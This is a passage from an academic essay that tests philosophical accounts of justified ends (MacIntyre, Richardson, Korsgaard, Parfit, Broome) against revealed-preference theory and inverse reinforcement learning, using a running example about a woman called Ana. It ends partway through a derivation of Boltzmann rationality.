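Alasdair MacIntyre is the best-known recent defender of this tradition. In *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity*, he asks what it is to have a good reason for desiring something. On his account, rational agents rank goods according to their place in a life that goes well, and try to bring their desires into line with the ranking. They learn to do this from other people, mostly in families, schools and workplaces. He opposes the view that a rational agent takes her own preferences as given and satisfies them as fully as she can. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he denies that a school serves its students by making them "autonomous preference maximizers", and holds that students need a sense of which ends should be theirs, as opposed to ends that others impose for purposes of their own.

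A Commonweal reviewer of the book argues that apprentices in a medieval workshop learned to want different things, whereas advertising only satisfies, or fails to satisfy, desires that people already have. People who work in advertising will therefore usually deliberate as Hume described. On this reading, the preference maximiser is a type of person that some institutions produce. A model that takes preferences as given might then fit Ana's choices about overtime well but her choices about her father badly.

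Wall (2025), in *MacIntyrean Ethics and Lessons About Teleological Ethical Theories*, objects that MacIntyre never develops the ultimate ends his theory needs, and so has no determinate basis for justifying one ranking of goods over another. MacIntyre could answer that people learn to rank goods by doing it and by defending particular rankings against particular criticisms, without first stating the ultimate end. This is plausible as an account of how people learn, but it leaves a problem about justification, since two communities could train their members to rank music and family in opposite ways. One answer, suggested by MacIntyre's earlier work, is that a tradition can defeat another by solving problems that the other recognises but cannot solve. But two traditions might each cope well enough with their own problems, and then neither ranking would defeat the other.

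### Working out what an end consists in

Aristotle also wrote a sentence that seems to support Hume's view: "We deliberate not about ends but about means." He explains that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They take the end for granted and look for a way to reach it.

Two philosophers helped change how people read Aristotle's statement that we deliberate about means and not ends, or whether they believed it. In "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962), Aurel Kolnai argued that Aristotle was wrong, because people rarely have only one end at stake, and different means to the same end affect their other ends differently. A doctor choosing between a painful treatment and one that leaves the patient less mobile has to consider how much comfort and movement matter, and so has to deliberate about ends. In "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975),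 David Wiggins argued that "means" is a misleading translation. Aristotle's Greek refers to "what is towards the end", which covers the parts of an end as well as its causes, so someone may begin with a vague end and deliberate about what would count as achieving it.

Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, want AI assistants to interpret people's aims along these lines. They connect the point to Aristotle's comparison between deliberation and geometry. A geometer inscribing a square in a circle cannot use just any method that produces the figure, because each step has to be a legitimate construction. They add that most of people's deepest concerns are underspecified. For example, people want fulfilling relationships and professional success without being sure what these would consist of.

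Henry Richardson stated the idea most carefully in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Specifying an end means adding detail about what, when, where, how or for whom. Whatever achieves the more detailed end must also achieve the original one. Specifying ends can remove a conflict between them without the need to weigh them on a common scale.

Ana wants to be a good daughter, but that aim gives her almost no guidance about what to do on Tuesday. It could mean doing whatever her father asks, but he would like her to marry his accountant, and she doesn't think being a good daughter requires that. It can't mean paying his bills either, since he has plenty of money but lacks company. Visiting every evening would give him company but would mean giving up her music, and he drove her to lessons for ten years so that she could have it. She decides that, for the two of them, being a good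 daughter means spending time together on things they both care about, so on Tuesdays she will practise the violin at his flat.

Ana's playing in her father's flat is part of being a good daughter, not a cause of it in the way that a train ticket causes her to arrive. She also now has a more definite end than she had that morning. An observer who studied her diary the week before could not have discovered exactly what she meant by being a good daughter, because there was no exact answer to find.

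A Humean will ask what made this specification better than its rivals. If it was her love of music and her affection for her father, deliberation only developed what she already wanted, and Williams's account allows for that. If nothing made it better, she just picked one. Richardson answers that a good specification makes a person's ends, principles and judgments about particular cases support one another, and that any of these may be revised, including the end she started with. Wiggins relies less on a general standard and more on close attention to the situation, through which a person sees which of their concerns matter most in it.

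These answers meet the charge of arbitrariness, since Ana had a good reason to reject the idea of obeying her father in everything. They are weaker against a Humean who accepts the whole account but says that it starts and finishes with what Ana cares about. A woman who wanted her father to fear her could specify that end just as carefully, and her ends could support one another just as well. Sparks and Wright have a reply, since they think that on Aristotle's view nobody can deliberate well towards a bad end, just as no geometer can construct a figure that does not admit of construction. But this reply relies on a prior judgment about which ends are bad, which specification does not supply. Specification produces a means-end ordering in which the means are often parts of the end. It is also meant to produce a justified ordering, but only piece by piece, where ends are vague or conflict.

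### Ends that people adopt in order to have ends

David Schmidtz, in "Choosing Ends" (1994), explains how someone could choose a new final end for a reason. He uses the term "maieutic ends", from the Greek word for midwifery, for goals that a person achieves by acquiring other goals, such as finding something to live for or settling on a career. Suppose Ana took up the violin at twelve because she was bored and wanted something to care about. Twenty years later, she plays for the sake of playing. Her need for something to care about gave her a reason to acquire this end.

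Schmidtz argues that playing the violin need not be only a means to having something to care about, because the reason for adopting an end can differ from the reason for pursuing it. If Ana still played only to have something to care about, she would not yet care about playing, and the plan would have failed. This seems right, and it gives another reason to resist Petersen's claim that any end a person acquires by some standard is really an instrument of that standard.

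The more serious objection is that almost any absorbing activity would have met Ana's need. Chess might have done as well, or a feud with the neighbours. Schmidtz can reply that a new end must also suit a person's talents, circumstances and existing ends, which may well rule out the feud. But several candidates will usually remain, and Ana's wish for something to care about was not itself chosen for a reason. Maieutic ends give final ends an unusual means-end ordering, which concerns how a person came to have them. This ordering does not rank music against chess for someone who loves both.

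### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Korsgaard tries to derive a requirement on ends from the mere fact that people act for reasons, most fully in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. When Ana wants to skip practice, she can ask whether that desire is a reason to skip it, and she needs a standard she endorses to answer. Korsgaard thinks such standards come from practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as violinist, daughter or friend.

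Ana could stop thinking of herself as a violinist, and would then lose the reasons that identity gave her. But she cannot give up all such identities, because she would then have no reason to do one thing rather than another. So her reason for taking any of them seriously is that she is a being who needs reasons to act, which Korsgaard, following Kant, calls her humanity. If Ana thinks practising is worth doing, she is committed to regarding her own humanity as valuable. Korsgaard had earlier reached the same conclusion, in "Kant's Formula of Humanity" (1986), by considering what makes an end good. Violin-playing is not good apart from anyone's interest in it. Ana makes it good by rationally choosing it, so she must take her capacity for rational choice to be a source of value.

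Rae Langton has objected that a source of value need not itself be valuable. A sleepless night can make a nap the next afternoon very valuable without being good itself. This objection has less force against the argument from practical identity, which concerns what Ana must endorse to have any reasons at all. But both versions must still show why Ana should value everyone else's humanity as well as her own. She could hold that her own capacity for choice is the source of her reasons, that her brother's is the source of his, and that his reasons have no claim on her. G. A. Cohen, replying to Korsgaard in the same book, described a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. His practical identity seems as firm as anyone's, and it requires him to do terrible things.

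Korsgaard replies that reasons are public in the way that the meanings of words are. If Ana's brother says "Stop, you're hurting me", she can't hear it as mere noise. Korsgaard argues that in understanding him, Ana already treats what he says as having a claim on her. Korsgaard grants that the Mafioso's code gives him a kind of obligation, but argues that if he reflected further, he would find that it conflicts with the value of humanity, on which all his reasons depend, and he would have to give it up. The analogy with meaning seems too weak to support Korsgaard's reply. To understand her brother, Ana has to recognise what he takes to be a reason for her to stop, but skilled bullies recognise such things very well and exploit them.

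If the argument succeeds, it justifies only a sparse ordering of ends. Nobody may pursue an end by treating people as mere tools, so Ana has to give up her plan to humiliate her brother at the family concert, however well it fits her other aims. Kant also thought that everyone must adopt two very general ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others, but he left people a good deal of latitude in how, and how much, to pursue each. Ana's violin practice falls fairly naturally under the first, and visiting her father under the second.

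### The man who does not mind pain on future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit held that reasons come from the things people want or want to avoid, not from the people who want them. His best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares about pleasure and pain as most people do, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds that day's pain in the ordinary way. He would therefore choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt and accepts that he will be the one in pain.

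This man's desires don't rest on false beliefs or bad reasoning. A Humean who holds that all reasons come from a person's desires, once such errors are corrected, therefore seems bound to say that the man has no reason to choose the milder operation when he books on Sunday. Parfit finds this absurd. The operation will be agony, which is a reason to avoid it, and the day of the week does not affect how bad it is. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued more generally that everyone has a reason to want to avoid all future agony, whatever they care about now.

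It is tempting to look for a fault in the man that a Humean could recognise. On Sunday he might pay £1 to move a mild operation from Wednesday to a much more painful slot on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, now that he minds, he might pay £100 to move it back, which leaves him £101 poorer with the appointment he started with. Nor can an observer fit both choices with a single reward function of the usual kind. Let $p$ be the reward for severe pain on Tuesday and $q$ the reward for mild pain on Wednesday, both negative, and ignore the small payments. Preferring Tuesday's operation on Sunday requires

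$$\gamma^2 p > \gamma^3 q, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \gamma q,$$

while postponing it on Tuesday requires $p < \gamma q$.

So his choices are inconsistent over time, but Parfit's objection doesn't depend on this inconsistency. Suppose the hospital allows no changes once a patient has booked. The man then can't act on his change of mind, and a reward function that ignores pain on Tuesdays fits every booking he makes. Parfit would still say he is making a mistake.

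Sharon Street, in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), argues that a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays need not be making a mistake when he books a painful operation for a Tuesday instead of a Wednesday. She thinks that a person's reasons depend on their own evaluative standpoint, and that critics condemn the man before they have properly imagined him. Anyone we can easily picture would dread the operation or regret the booking, and so would have reasons of his own to choose Wednesday. If we suppose that the man has no such attitudes, and that his indifference survives full information and careful reflection, we are imagining someone very unlike any human being. Street thinks it is then no longer obvious that he has a reason to care.

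Parfit's defenders can reply that the man will suffer on Tuesday just as much as a more ordinary person would, and that the objection rested entirely on this. Street seems right that the example draws some of its force from attitudes that readers add to it. But her defence makes it plausible that the man's attitudes could be coherent, and someone who thinks that agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it never denied this. The disagreement is about whether coherence is enough, and the example does little to settle it.

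On Parfit's view, ends have a justified ordering in the fullest sense, because a person can know all the facts, have perfectly coherent attitudes and still want the wrong things. His example supports only a small part of that ordering. It rules out ignoring one's own agony because of the day it falls on, but implies nothing about music and fathers.

### How complete a ranking reason could supply

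The idea of a last end comes closest to supporting a complete ranking. If the last end were a single measurable thing, such as pleasure, reason could rank any two options by how much of it they would bring. But Aristotle rejects a life devoted to pleasure, and on the inclusive reading happiness contains many goods with no fixed rate of exchange between them. MacIntyre asks rational agents to rank their goods, but only as far as their own lives require, which falls well short of ranking every possible option. Richardson designed specification to resolve conflicts without a common scale, so it yields a ranking only where someone has deliberated.

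Korsgaard's argument mainly rules ends out. Parfit's theory could in principle rank everything if the facts about each option always settled which one people had more reason to want, but he thought that many comparisons are imprecise, which leaves some options incomparable. A utility function requires a ranking of every pair of options, so even an observer who was sure that Hume was wrong about ends would have to base many of those rankings on something other than reason.

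## What consistent choices show and what they leave open

Economists usually base such rankings on what people choose. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that they stop treating utility as a quantity in the consumer's mind and start from what she buys at given prices. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. Samuelson required only that she not buy the other basket when she could afford either. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended this requirement to chains of purchases, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out exactly when a finite list of purchases could have come from someone maximising a utility function.

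### From purchases to a utility function

Suppose Ana spends £50 a month on violin lessons and train journeys to her father. In May a lesson costs £10 and a journey costs £20, and she buys one lesson and two journeys. In June the prices swap, and she buys two lessons and one journey. The June basket would have cost only £40 in May, and the May basket would have cost only £40 in June. Each month she turned down a basket that would have left her £10 to spend on more lessons or journeys. If she always prefers more to less, her May purchase shows that she strictly prefers the May basket, and her June purchase shows that she strictly prefers the June basket.

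Ana breaks a condition called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. She directly reveals a preference for basket $x$ over basket $y$ if she buys $x$ when $y$ costs no more. She indirectly reveals one if a chain of direct preferences leads from $x$ to $y$. If she has revealed a preference for $x$ over $y$ in either way, she violates GARP by buying $y$ when $x$ is strictly cheaper.

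Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function fits it, assuming that the buyer always wants more of something. The function comes from a recipe. If Ana bought basket $x_i$ at prices $p_i$, look for a number $U_i$ and a positive number $\lambda_i$ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases $i$ and $j$,

$$U_j \le U_i + \lambda_i\, p_i \cdot (x_j - x_i).$$

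The term $p_i \cdot (x_j - x_i)$ is the extra cost of basket $j$ at the prices of purchase $i$, and $\lambda_i$ converts money into utility. For Ana's two purchases, the extra cost is 4 − 5 = −1 both times. The inequality for May requires $U_{\text{June}}$ to be smaller than $U_{\text{May}}$, but the inequality for June requires it to be larger, so no numbers satisfy both inequalities.

Now suppose she had bought three lessons and one journey in May, and one lesson and three journeys in June. Each basket costs 5 in its own month and 7 in the other, so she never turned down one of them when she could afford it. Setting both $U$s to 0 and both $\lambda$s to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and the recipe then gives the utility function

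$$u(x, y) = \min(x + 2y - 5,\; 2x + y - 5)$$

for $x$ lessons and $y$ journeys. Nothing she could afford in either month scores above zero, and both of her purchases score exactly zero.

Other functions fit Ana's purchases just as well. If lessons and journeys come only in whole numbers, multiplying the two quantities together also makes both purchases the best she could afford. But the two functions rank some baskets she hasn't bought differently. The first puts six lessons and no journeys above one of each, while the product puts them below. So an observer who knows that Ana is consistent may still not know whether she would give up seeing her father altogether for enough lessons.

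The assumption that she always wants more of something is easy to overlook. Without it, a function that gives every basket the same number would fit any purchases, because someone who is indifferent to everything can't choose wrongly. So we can't use even this very permissive test to detect inconsistency without assuming a little about what people want.

Since almost everyone slips occasionally, Afriat later proposed an index of how badly a buyer breaks GARP. To calculate it, we shrink every budget by the same proportion when checking which baskets she could have afforded, and find the smallest reduction that removes all the conflicts. The index is the fraction of each budget that remains. For Ana's original purchases, cutting each £50 budget to £40 makes it equal to the cost of the rejected basket. Her choices then no longer show a strict preference for each basket over the other, so her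 efficiency index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent buyer has an index of 1.

### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured this index for 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households. Each participant made 25 choices online. For each one, a computer drew a budget line at random, and the participant divided points between two accounts, one of which was usually cheaper than the other. The computer picked one round to pay, and in that round one of the two accounts, each equally likely, paid a quarter of a euro per point. The index averaged 0.881, so on average budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove a participant's violations. The average was higher, at 0.954, in an earlier laboratory study of 93 students and staff at Berkeley, even though they faced 50 budget lines, which makes the test stricter.

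Scores varied with age, income and education. Older participants scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes about 3 points lower than people on high incomes. Among 517 households, those scoring one standard deviation higher had about 18 per cent more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers added further controls. This suggests the index measures something that matters outside the experiment, though that might be care or skill with numbers more than a clear idea of what one wants.

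Someone can make very strange choices and still get a perfect score. A person who puts every point in the same account, whatever the prices, satisfies GARP because they maximise a simple utility function, the number of points in that account. Yet whenever that account is the more expensive one, they could have had more points in the other account with the same chance of payment. Few participants behaved like this, but many made smaller errors of the same kind. To detect them, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the prices and amounts swapped between the two accounts, and calculated the index for the doubled data. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

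The mirrored test assumes that people don't care which account their money comes from. Choi and colleagues labelled the accounts blue and red, and someone who just liked winning from the blue account could score 1 on the original test and badly on the mirrored one. Hardly anyone has that preference, so the assumption is sensible here, but it goes beyond consistency because a consistent person could have it.

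### Order without reasoning about ends

Animals' choices can also fit parts of consumer theory. In the 1970s, John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and colleagues gave rats a daily allowance of lever presses to use on root beer and Tom Collins mix. When the experimenters required more presses for the same amount of one drink, they adjusted the allowance so that the rat could still get its old mixture. The rats shifted towards the other drink, as a consumer with stable preferences would, though presumably without having thought about whether either drink was worth wanting.

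Gary Becker showed in 1962 that some of the order in people's choices can come from the budget itself. If shoppers choosing between two goods each pick a point on their budget line at random, with every point equally likely, they spend on average half their money on each good. With $m$ to spend, the average shopper therefore buys $m/2p$ of a good that costs $p$. If the price doubles, average purchases halve. Someone who wanted to maximise the product of the two quantities would buy the same amounts as the average shopper. An economist who saw only the averages could fit that utility function perfectly, although none of the shoppers was maximising anything.

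Becker's shoppers would look much less orderly individually than as a crowd, because random choosers often violate GARP. Records of individual choices, like those Choi and colleagues collected, can therefore reveal some disorder that averages hide. But neither the rats nor the crowd needed reason to set their ends, which is what a Humean would expect. If Ana's choices are consistent, that is some evidence that she has a consistent ordering, but not that the ordering is justified.

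### Whether people want to be consistent

A Humean who does not claim that reason requires consistency can still ask whether people hold themselves to it. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tried to find out whether people who violate the axioms of decision theory do so by mistake or on purpose.

The most influential of these is Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They showed 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, a series of abstract rules and asked whether they would let each rule choose between lotteries for them. One rule, transitivity, would automatically pick A over C if a participant had picked A over B and B over C. Every sensible rule had a deliberately silly opposite, which for transitivity meant picking C over A. About 85 per cent of participants accepted a typical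 sensible rule, compared with about 10 per cent for a typical opposite.

The participants then chose among lotteries that earlier experimenters had found likely to produce violations. Accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. They broke rules they had accepted 30 per cent of the time and rules they had declined 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and let them change either or leave both alone. Across 468 conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent, gave up the rule in 13 per cent, and left the conflict standing in 37 per cent. Only 41 of the conflicts involved transitivity, but in those participants changed their choices to fit the rule 66 per cent of the time and gave up the rule 5 per cent of the time.

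Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, found the evidence less general when they reanalysed it rule by rule. Participants were reliably more willing to correct their choices for a sensible rule than for its opposite only when the rule was transitivity or the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second rule, someone who picks A from a set of three options should still pick A if one of the others is removed. They then tested this second rule in a new online experiment with 451 people and confirmed the effect, but it was much smaller. On average, people corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the rule, against 7 per cent for its opposite. In the new experiment, 51 per cent of participants accepted the opposite rule, so accepting a rule in this kind of experiment may not show much commitment to it.

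People seem less committed to other axioms. The independence axiom requires someone who prefers one lottery to another to keep that preference when the same third lottery is mixed into both. Bayle and colleagues note that Humphrey and Kruse found that people went on violating this axiom even after reading arguments for it. Some may not have followed the arguments, since mixtures of lotteries are hard to think about, while others may have understood them and disagreed.

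For transitivity, then, a Humean has a modest basis for criticising some circular preferences. If Ana wants her ranking of evenings to have no cycles but it has one, she has failed by her own standard. If she doesn't want this, the experiments are no grounds for calling her irrational. The experiments also depend on Nielsen and Rehbeck's assumption that a lottery is the same option whatever the alternative, and the participants had no say in that. The assumption is fairly safe for lotteries with small money prizes, but much less safe for evenings with one's father.

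### Maurice's holiday

John Broome based an argument against Humeans on this assumption. His *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) starts from the Humean belief that no single preference can be irrational. Moderate Humeans, unlike extreme ones, add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as intransitive preferences, or preferring a means that leads to a worse result when one has no other reason to favour it. Broome thinks moderate Humeans are committed to the extreme position.

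His example, as retold by Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, is a man called Maurice. Offered Rome or mountaineering, Maurice chooses Rome. Offered home or Rome, he chooses home. Offered mountaineering or home, he chooses mountaineering. This looks like a cycle, but Maurice has an explanation. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. He therefore sees two different options where an observer sees one, and his ranking of the four is perfectly transitive:

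$$\text{home, not Rome} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountaineering} \succ \text{home, not mountaineering}$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to". His explanation seems reasonable enough, but anyone can use the same method. Take Ana's circular preferences among practising, visiting and overtime, and describe each activity together with the alternative, as in "practising when she could have visited". There are now six options, and each of them occurs in only one of her three choices. Give the options she chose a 1 and the options she rejected a 0, and this utility function fits. It would have fitted just as well if she had chosen differently every time. With $n$ activities there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)$ finely described options, two for each pair, so no option ever turns up in two choices that could conflict.

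Transitivity would still apply to a complete ranking of the finer options, but most of the comparisons in that ranking can never arise as choices. For example, nobody can offer Maurice a choice between "home, not Rome" and "home, not mountaineering". Broome calls a preference practical if someone could actually face a choice between the two options. A Humean must let Maurice have whatever other preferences he likes, so Maurice can always fill in the rest of the ranking in a way that makes his practical preferences consistent. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean has to permit any pattern of practical preferences, which means that nobody's choices can violate transitivity.

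Broome offers two ways to avoid this. We could count options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people distinguish options however they like, but require them to be indifferent between two options when the distinction gives them no rational ground for a preference. Suppose it is irrational for Maurice to care about looking like a coward. Then his two ways of staying at home are either the same option or two options that he has to rank equally, and either way his preferences are cyclic again. But a Humean can't accept either proposal, since each implies that some preferences are irrational in themselves.

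If Broome is right, even consistency requires some rational limits on what people may care about, but those limits can be narrow. A principle that the colour of an account makes no difference would be enough to justify the mirrored test of the Dutch participants, and a principle that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is would be enough to fault Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays. Neither principle implies anything about whether Ana should rank her music above her father, and most of a justified ordering would remain as disputed as before.

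### What Maurice cares about

James Dreier defended the moderate Humean in 1996. According to Mamou, he thought that Maurice's own concerns could limit how finely his options are described. On this view, we should ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares about what he would be turning down. If so, his choices are consistent. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed it but didn't care about the difference between staying at home in the two cases, his preferences are irrational. We would not need to decide whether the fear of looking cowardly is sensible.

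Dreier suggests asking Maurice to imagine a choice he could never face, between going mountaineering and staying at home having turned down only Rome. If he would choose to stay at home, his objection to staying there does depend on having refused the mountains.

Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she feels homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, so between those two she stays at home. Nothing in this story suggests that she would turn down the mountains in Dreier's imaginary choice. She therefore fails his test, although her preferences seem quite reasonable. Mamou also describes Alanis, who is like Mauricette except that she happens to prefer staying at home in the imaginary choice. Alanis passes, but the preference that lets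 her pass doesn't explain her cycle.

These cases count against Dreier's test more than against his reply. Mauricette distinguishes two ways of going to Rome, where Maurice distinguishes two ways of staying at home, and her ranking is

$$\text{Rome, not mountaineering} \succ \text{mountaineering} \succ \text{home} \succ \text{Rome, not home}.$$

Asking her about Rome would have revealed this. Mamou objects that a test covering every such comparison would be very demanding and would put the burden of proof on the person choosing. That objection is fair if the aim is to certify that someone is rational. An observer who wants to know what Mauricette prefers just has to ask more questions, because her three holiday choices are identical to Maurice's and can't show what either of them cares about.

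Broome might answer that Dreier has made consistency too easy, since someone who sincerely cared about every contrast between options could never be inconsistent. A Humean can accept this, because such a person would be very odd but wouldn't obviously serve their own concerns badly. People who don't care about the contrasts that would excuse them can still be called inconsistent, and they probably include most people with circular preferences.

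### Menus that change what an option is

Amartya Sen's examples show why we can't simply forbid fine-grained descriptions of options. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You choose a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples, you politely take the small one. These choices form a cycle only if taking the large apple counts as the same act whatever it leaves for your friend.

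In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites you home for tea, and you accept. If he had invited you to have either tea or cocaine, you would have declined. Adding an option you didn't want has changed your decision, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the experiment by Bayle and colleagues, 78 per cent of the participants accepted this rule. But you haven't made a mistake, because you learned something about your host from the offer of cocaine that makes tea with him less attractive.

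Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent just by comparing them with one another, because we also need to know what the person values or is trying to do. His conclusion is less demanding than Broome's, because it doesn't require the person's values to be rationally justified. Someone who values good manners chooses consistently in the fruit example, whether or not rationality requires good manners.

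Philip Pettit's account, which Mamou discusses, suggests how an observer might tell a genuine explanation from an excuse. Pettit thinks that people want options because of their properties. Going to the cinema tonight might appeal to John because it is entertaining but put him off because it would disappoint his mother. On this account, Maurice's two ways of staying at home differ for him because one of them looks cowardly. Staying at home could also look cowardly when the alternative is a parachute jump. If Maurice refuses to stay at home then too, his explanation gains support, but if he stays happily, it was probably an excuse. A description that attaches a separate number to every option in every pair fits his past choices perfectly but doesn't predict what he would do in this new case.

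### Choosing states for a reward function

Anyone who sets up an inverse reinforcement learning system must also decide what counts as a different option. A reward function can reflect a concern only if the states record what the concern is about. If Ana's reward depends only on which activity she picks, no reward function fits her circular preferences. Adding the alternative to the state, as in "free to practise or visit", is the redescription that worried Broome, and it lets a reward function fit any pattern of choices.

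The same problem arises over time. Suppose Ana is free on Mondays and Tuesdays, and would like to do the same thing on both evenings. Two evenings of practice in a row let her finish learning a piece, and two evenings with her father let them finish a film. Splitting the evenings does neither. If the state is just the day of the week, the value of a plan is the sum of a Monday number and a Tuesday number. Call these $m_P$ and $t_P$ for practising and $m_V$ and $t_V$ for visiting, with any discount already included in the Tuesday numbers. The two plans she likes are then worth

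$$(m_P + t_P) + (m_V + t_V)$$

in total, and the two plans she dislikes are worth

$$(m_P + t_V) + (m_V + t_P).$$

These totals contain the same four numbers, so they are equal. But if each plan she likes were worth more than either plan she dislikes, the first total would be larger. So no choice of numbers can represent what she wants.

This proof assumes that what Ana does on Monday doesn't affect which state she is in on Tuesday. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an argument without that assumption, using the task "always go in the same direction". A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the present state and what happens next, not on how the agent got there. If two policies are both optimal under such a reward, every action either one takes is among the best available in its state. A policy that copies one in some states and the other elsewhere also takes only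 best actions, so it is optimal too. A Markovian reward that made both "always left" and "always right" optimal would therefore also make switching between them optimal.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved more generally that Markovian rewards can't express every task, though they can express many. This holds whether a task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of courses of events. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward when there is one and correctly report when there isn't. These algorithms help designers who can already say what they want done, but someone trying to discover what Ana wants has no task to give them.

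The remedy is to include more of the past in the state. If Tuesday's state records what Ana did on Monday, a reward of 1 for repeating it and 0 for anything else expresses her goal exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend tools of this kind for preferences that extend over time, including "reward machines", which track a few relevant facts about the past and base the reward on them.

Suppose a designer doesn't know which facts are relevant and includes them all, so that each state is the entire history up to that evening. Over 20 weeks of free Mondays and Tuesdays, with two possible activities each evening, there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories. Ana lives through only 40 of them, once each. Whatever she does, we can assign a reward of 1 to the activity she chooses after each history and 0 to the other, which makes her behaviour the unique best way to act. The observer can therefore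 never find her acting against her goal, and learns nothing about what she will do next.

Even this designer cannot capture the goal of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. As *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out, no reward of this kind makes that uniquely best. If all three moves are equally rewarding, playing rock every time does just as well. Adding the history to the state doesn't help, because the same is true after every history.

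A record of behaviour can show that the states are too coarse. Suppose that in ten of the 20 weeks Ana practised on both evenings, and in the other ten she visited her father on both. An observer who uses only the day of the week will see someone who practises on half of Mondays and half of Tuesdays and seems not to mind which she does. But if she chose independently each evening with even odds, the chance that both evenings would match in all 20 weeks would be about one in a million. An observer who checks for patterns across evenings will therefore notice that the coarse description is almost certainly wrong.

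It is much harder to show from the record that the states are fine-grained enough. Ana might repeat Monday's activity because she likes to finish things, or because her father sulks if she comes only once, and the difference would matter if he moved away. No finite diary can test every distinction she might care about, so the observer has to assume that most of them don't matter to her, even before asking which of her choices were mistakes. But this assumption is about Ana's psychology, and it can be true even if Hume was right that it wouldn't be contrary to reason for her to care about those distinctions.

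## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward, and what it assumes

After settling on a set of states, an observer using IRL must also assume a rule for how Ana's wants, represented as rewards, lead to her choices. The observer then works out which rewards would have led to the choices in the diary. Usually many would have, so the observer has to pick one or spread probability over several.

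### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with an agent who always does what is best. In the simplest version the reward depends only on the state, so it is a list $R$ with one number per state. Call whatever the agent does in each state $a_1$, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities with which action $a$ leads from one state to another. The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there on. With $I$ for the identity matrix, the list of values is

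$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

The agent's policy is optimal if no other action would lead, on average, to states with a higher value. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes this as $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition, which must hold for every alternative action $a$:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

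Suppose Ana is in practice the day after she practises and rusty otherwise, and that she practises every evening. If being in practice has reward $g$ and being rusty has reward $b$, the condition reduces to $g \ge b$. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, and so do 1,000 and 999.

A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, whatever the behaviour, because the left-hand side is then zero. If nothing matters to Ana, every policy is as good as every other, including hers. Afriat had to assume, for much the same reason, that buyers always want more of something.

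Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy, and they suggest choosing the reward that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the largest margin. Linear programming can find that reward quickly. But if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the rule gives Ana 1 for being in practice and −1 for being rusty, and nothing in her diary supports feelings that strong. Ng and Russell offer the rule only as a heuristic, and it is probably best understood as a way to get some answer instead of none.

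Another difficulty is that people are not perfectly consistent. Suppose that on 100 evenings, all in the same state, Ana chooses between visiting her father and working overtime. She visits on 88 and works on 12. An observer who assumes that she always does what is best has to conclude that the two options are exactly equal in value, because she chose both. The observer would have to conclude the same if she had worked overtime on only one evening.

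### Ana's 88 evenings

Most later methods therefore assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant $\beta$. For Ana's two options this gives the Bradley–Terry formula again, with $\beta$ multiplying the gap:

$$P(\text{visit}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(Q(\text{visit}) - Q(\text{work}))}},$$

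where $Q$ is the value of an option, meaning tonight's reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows. Setting the probability to 0.88 and solving gives

$$\beta\,\big(Q(\text{visit}) - Q(\text{work})\big) = \ln\frac{88}{12} \approx 2.$$

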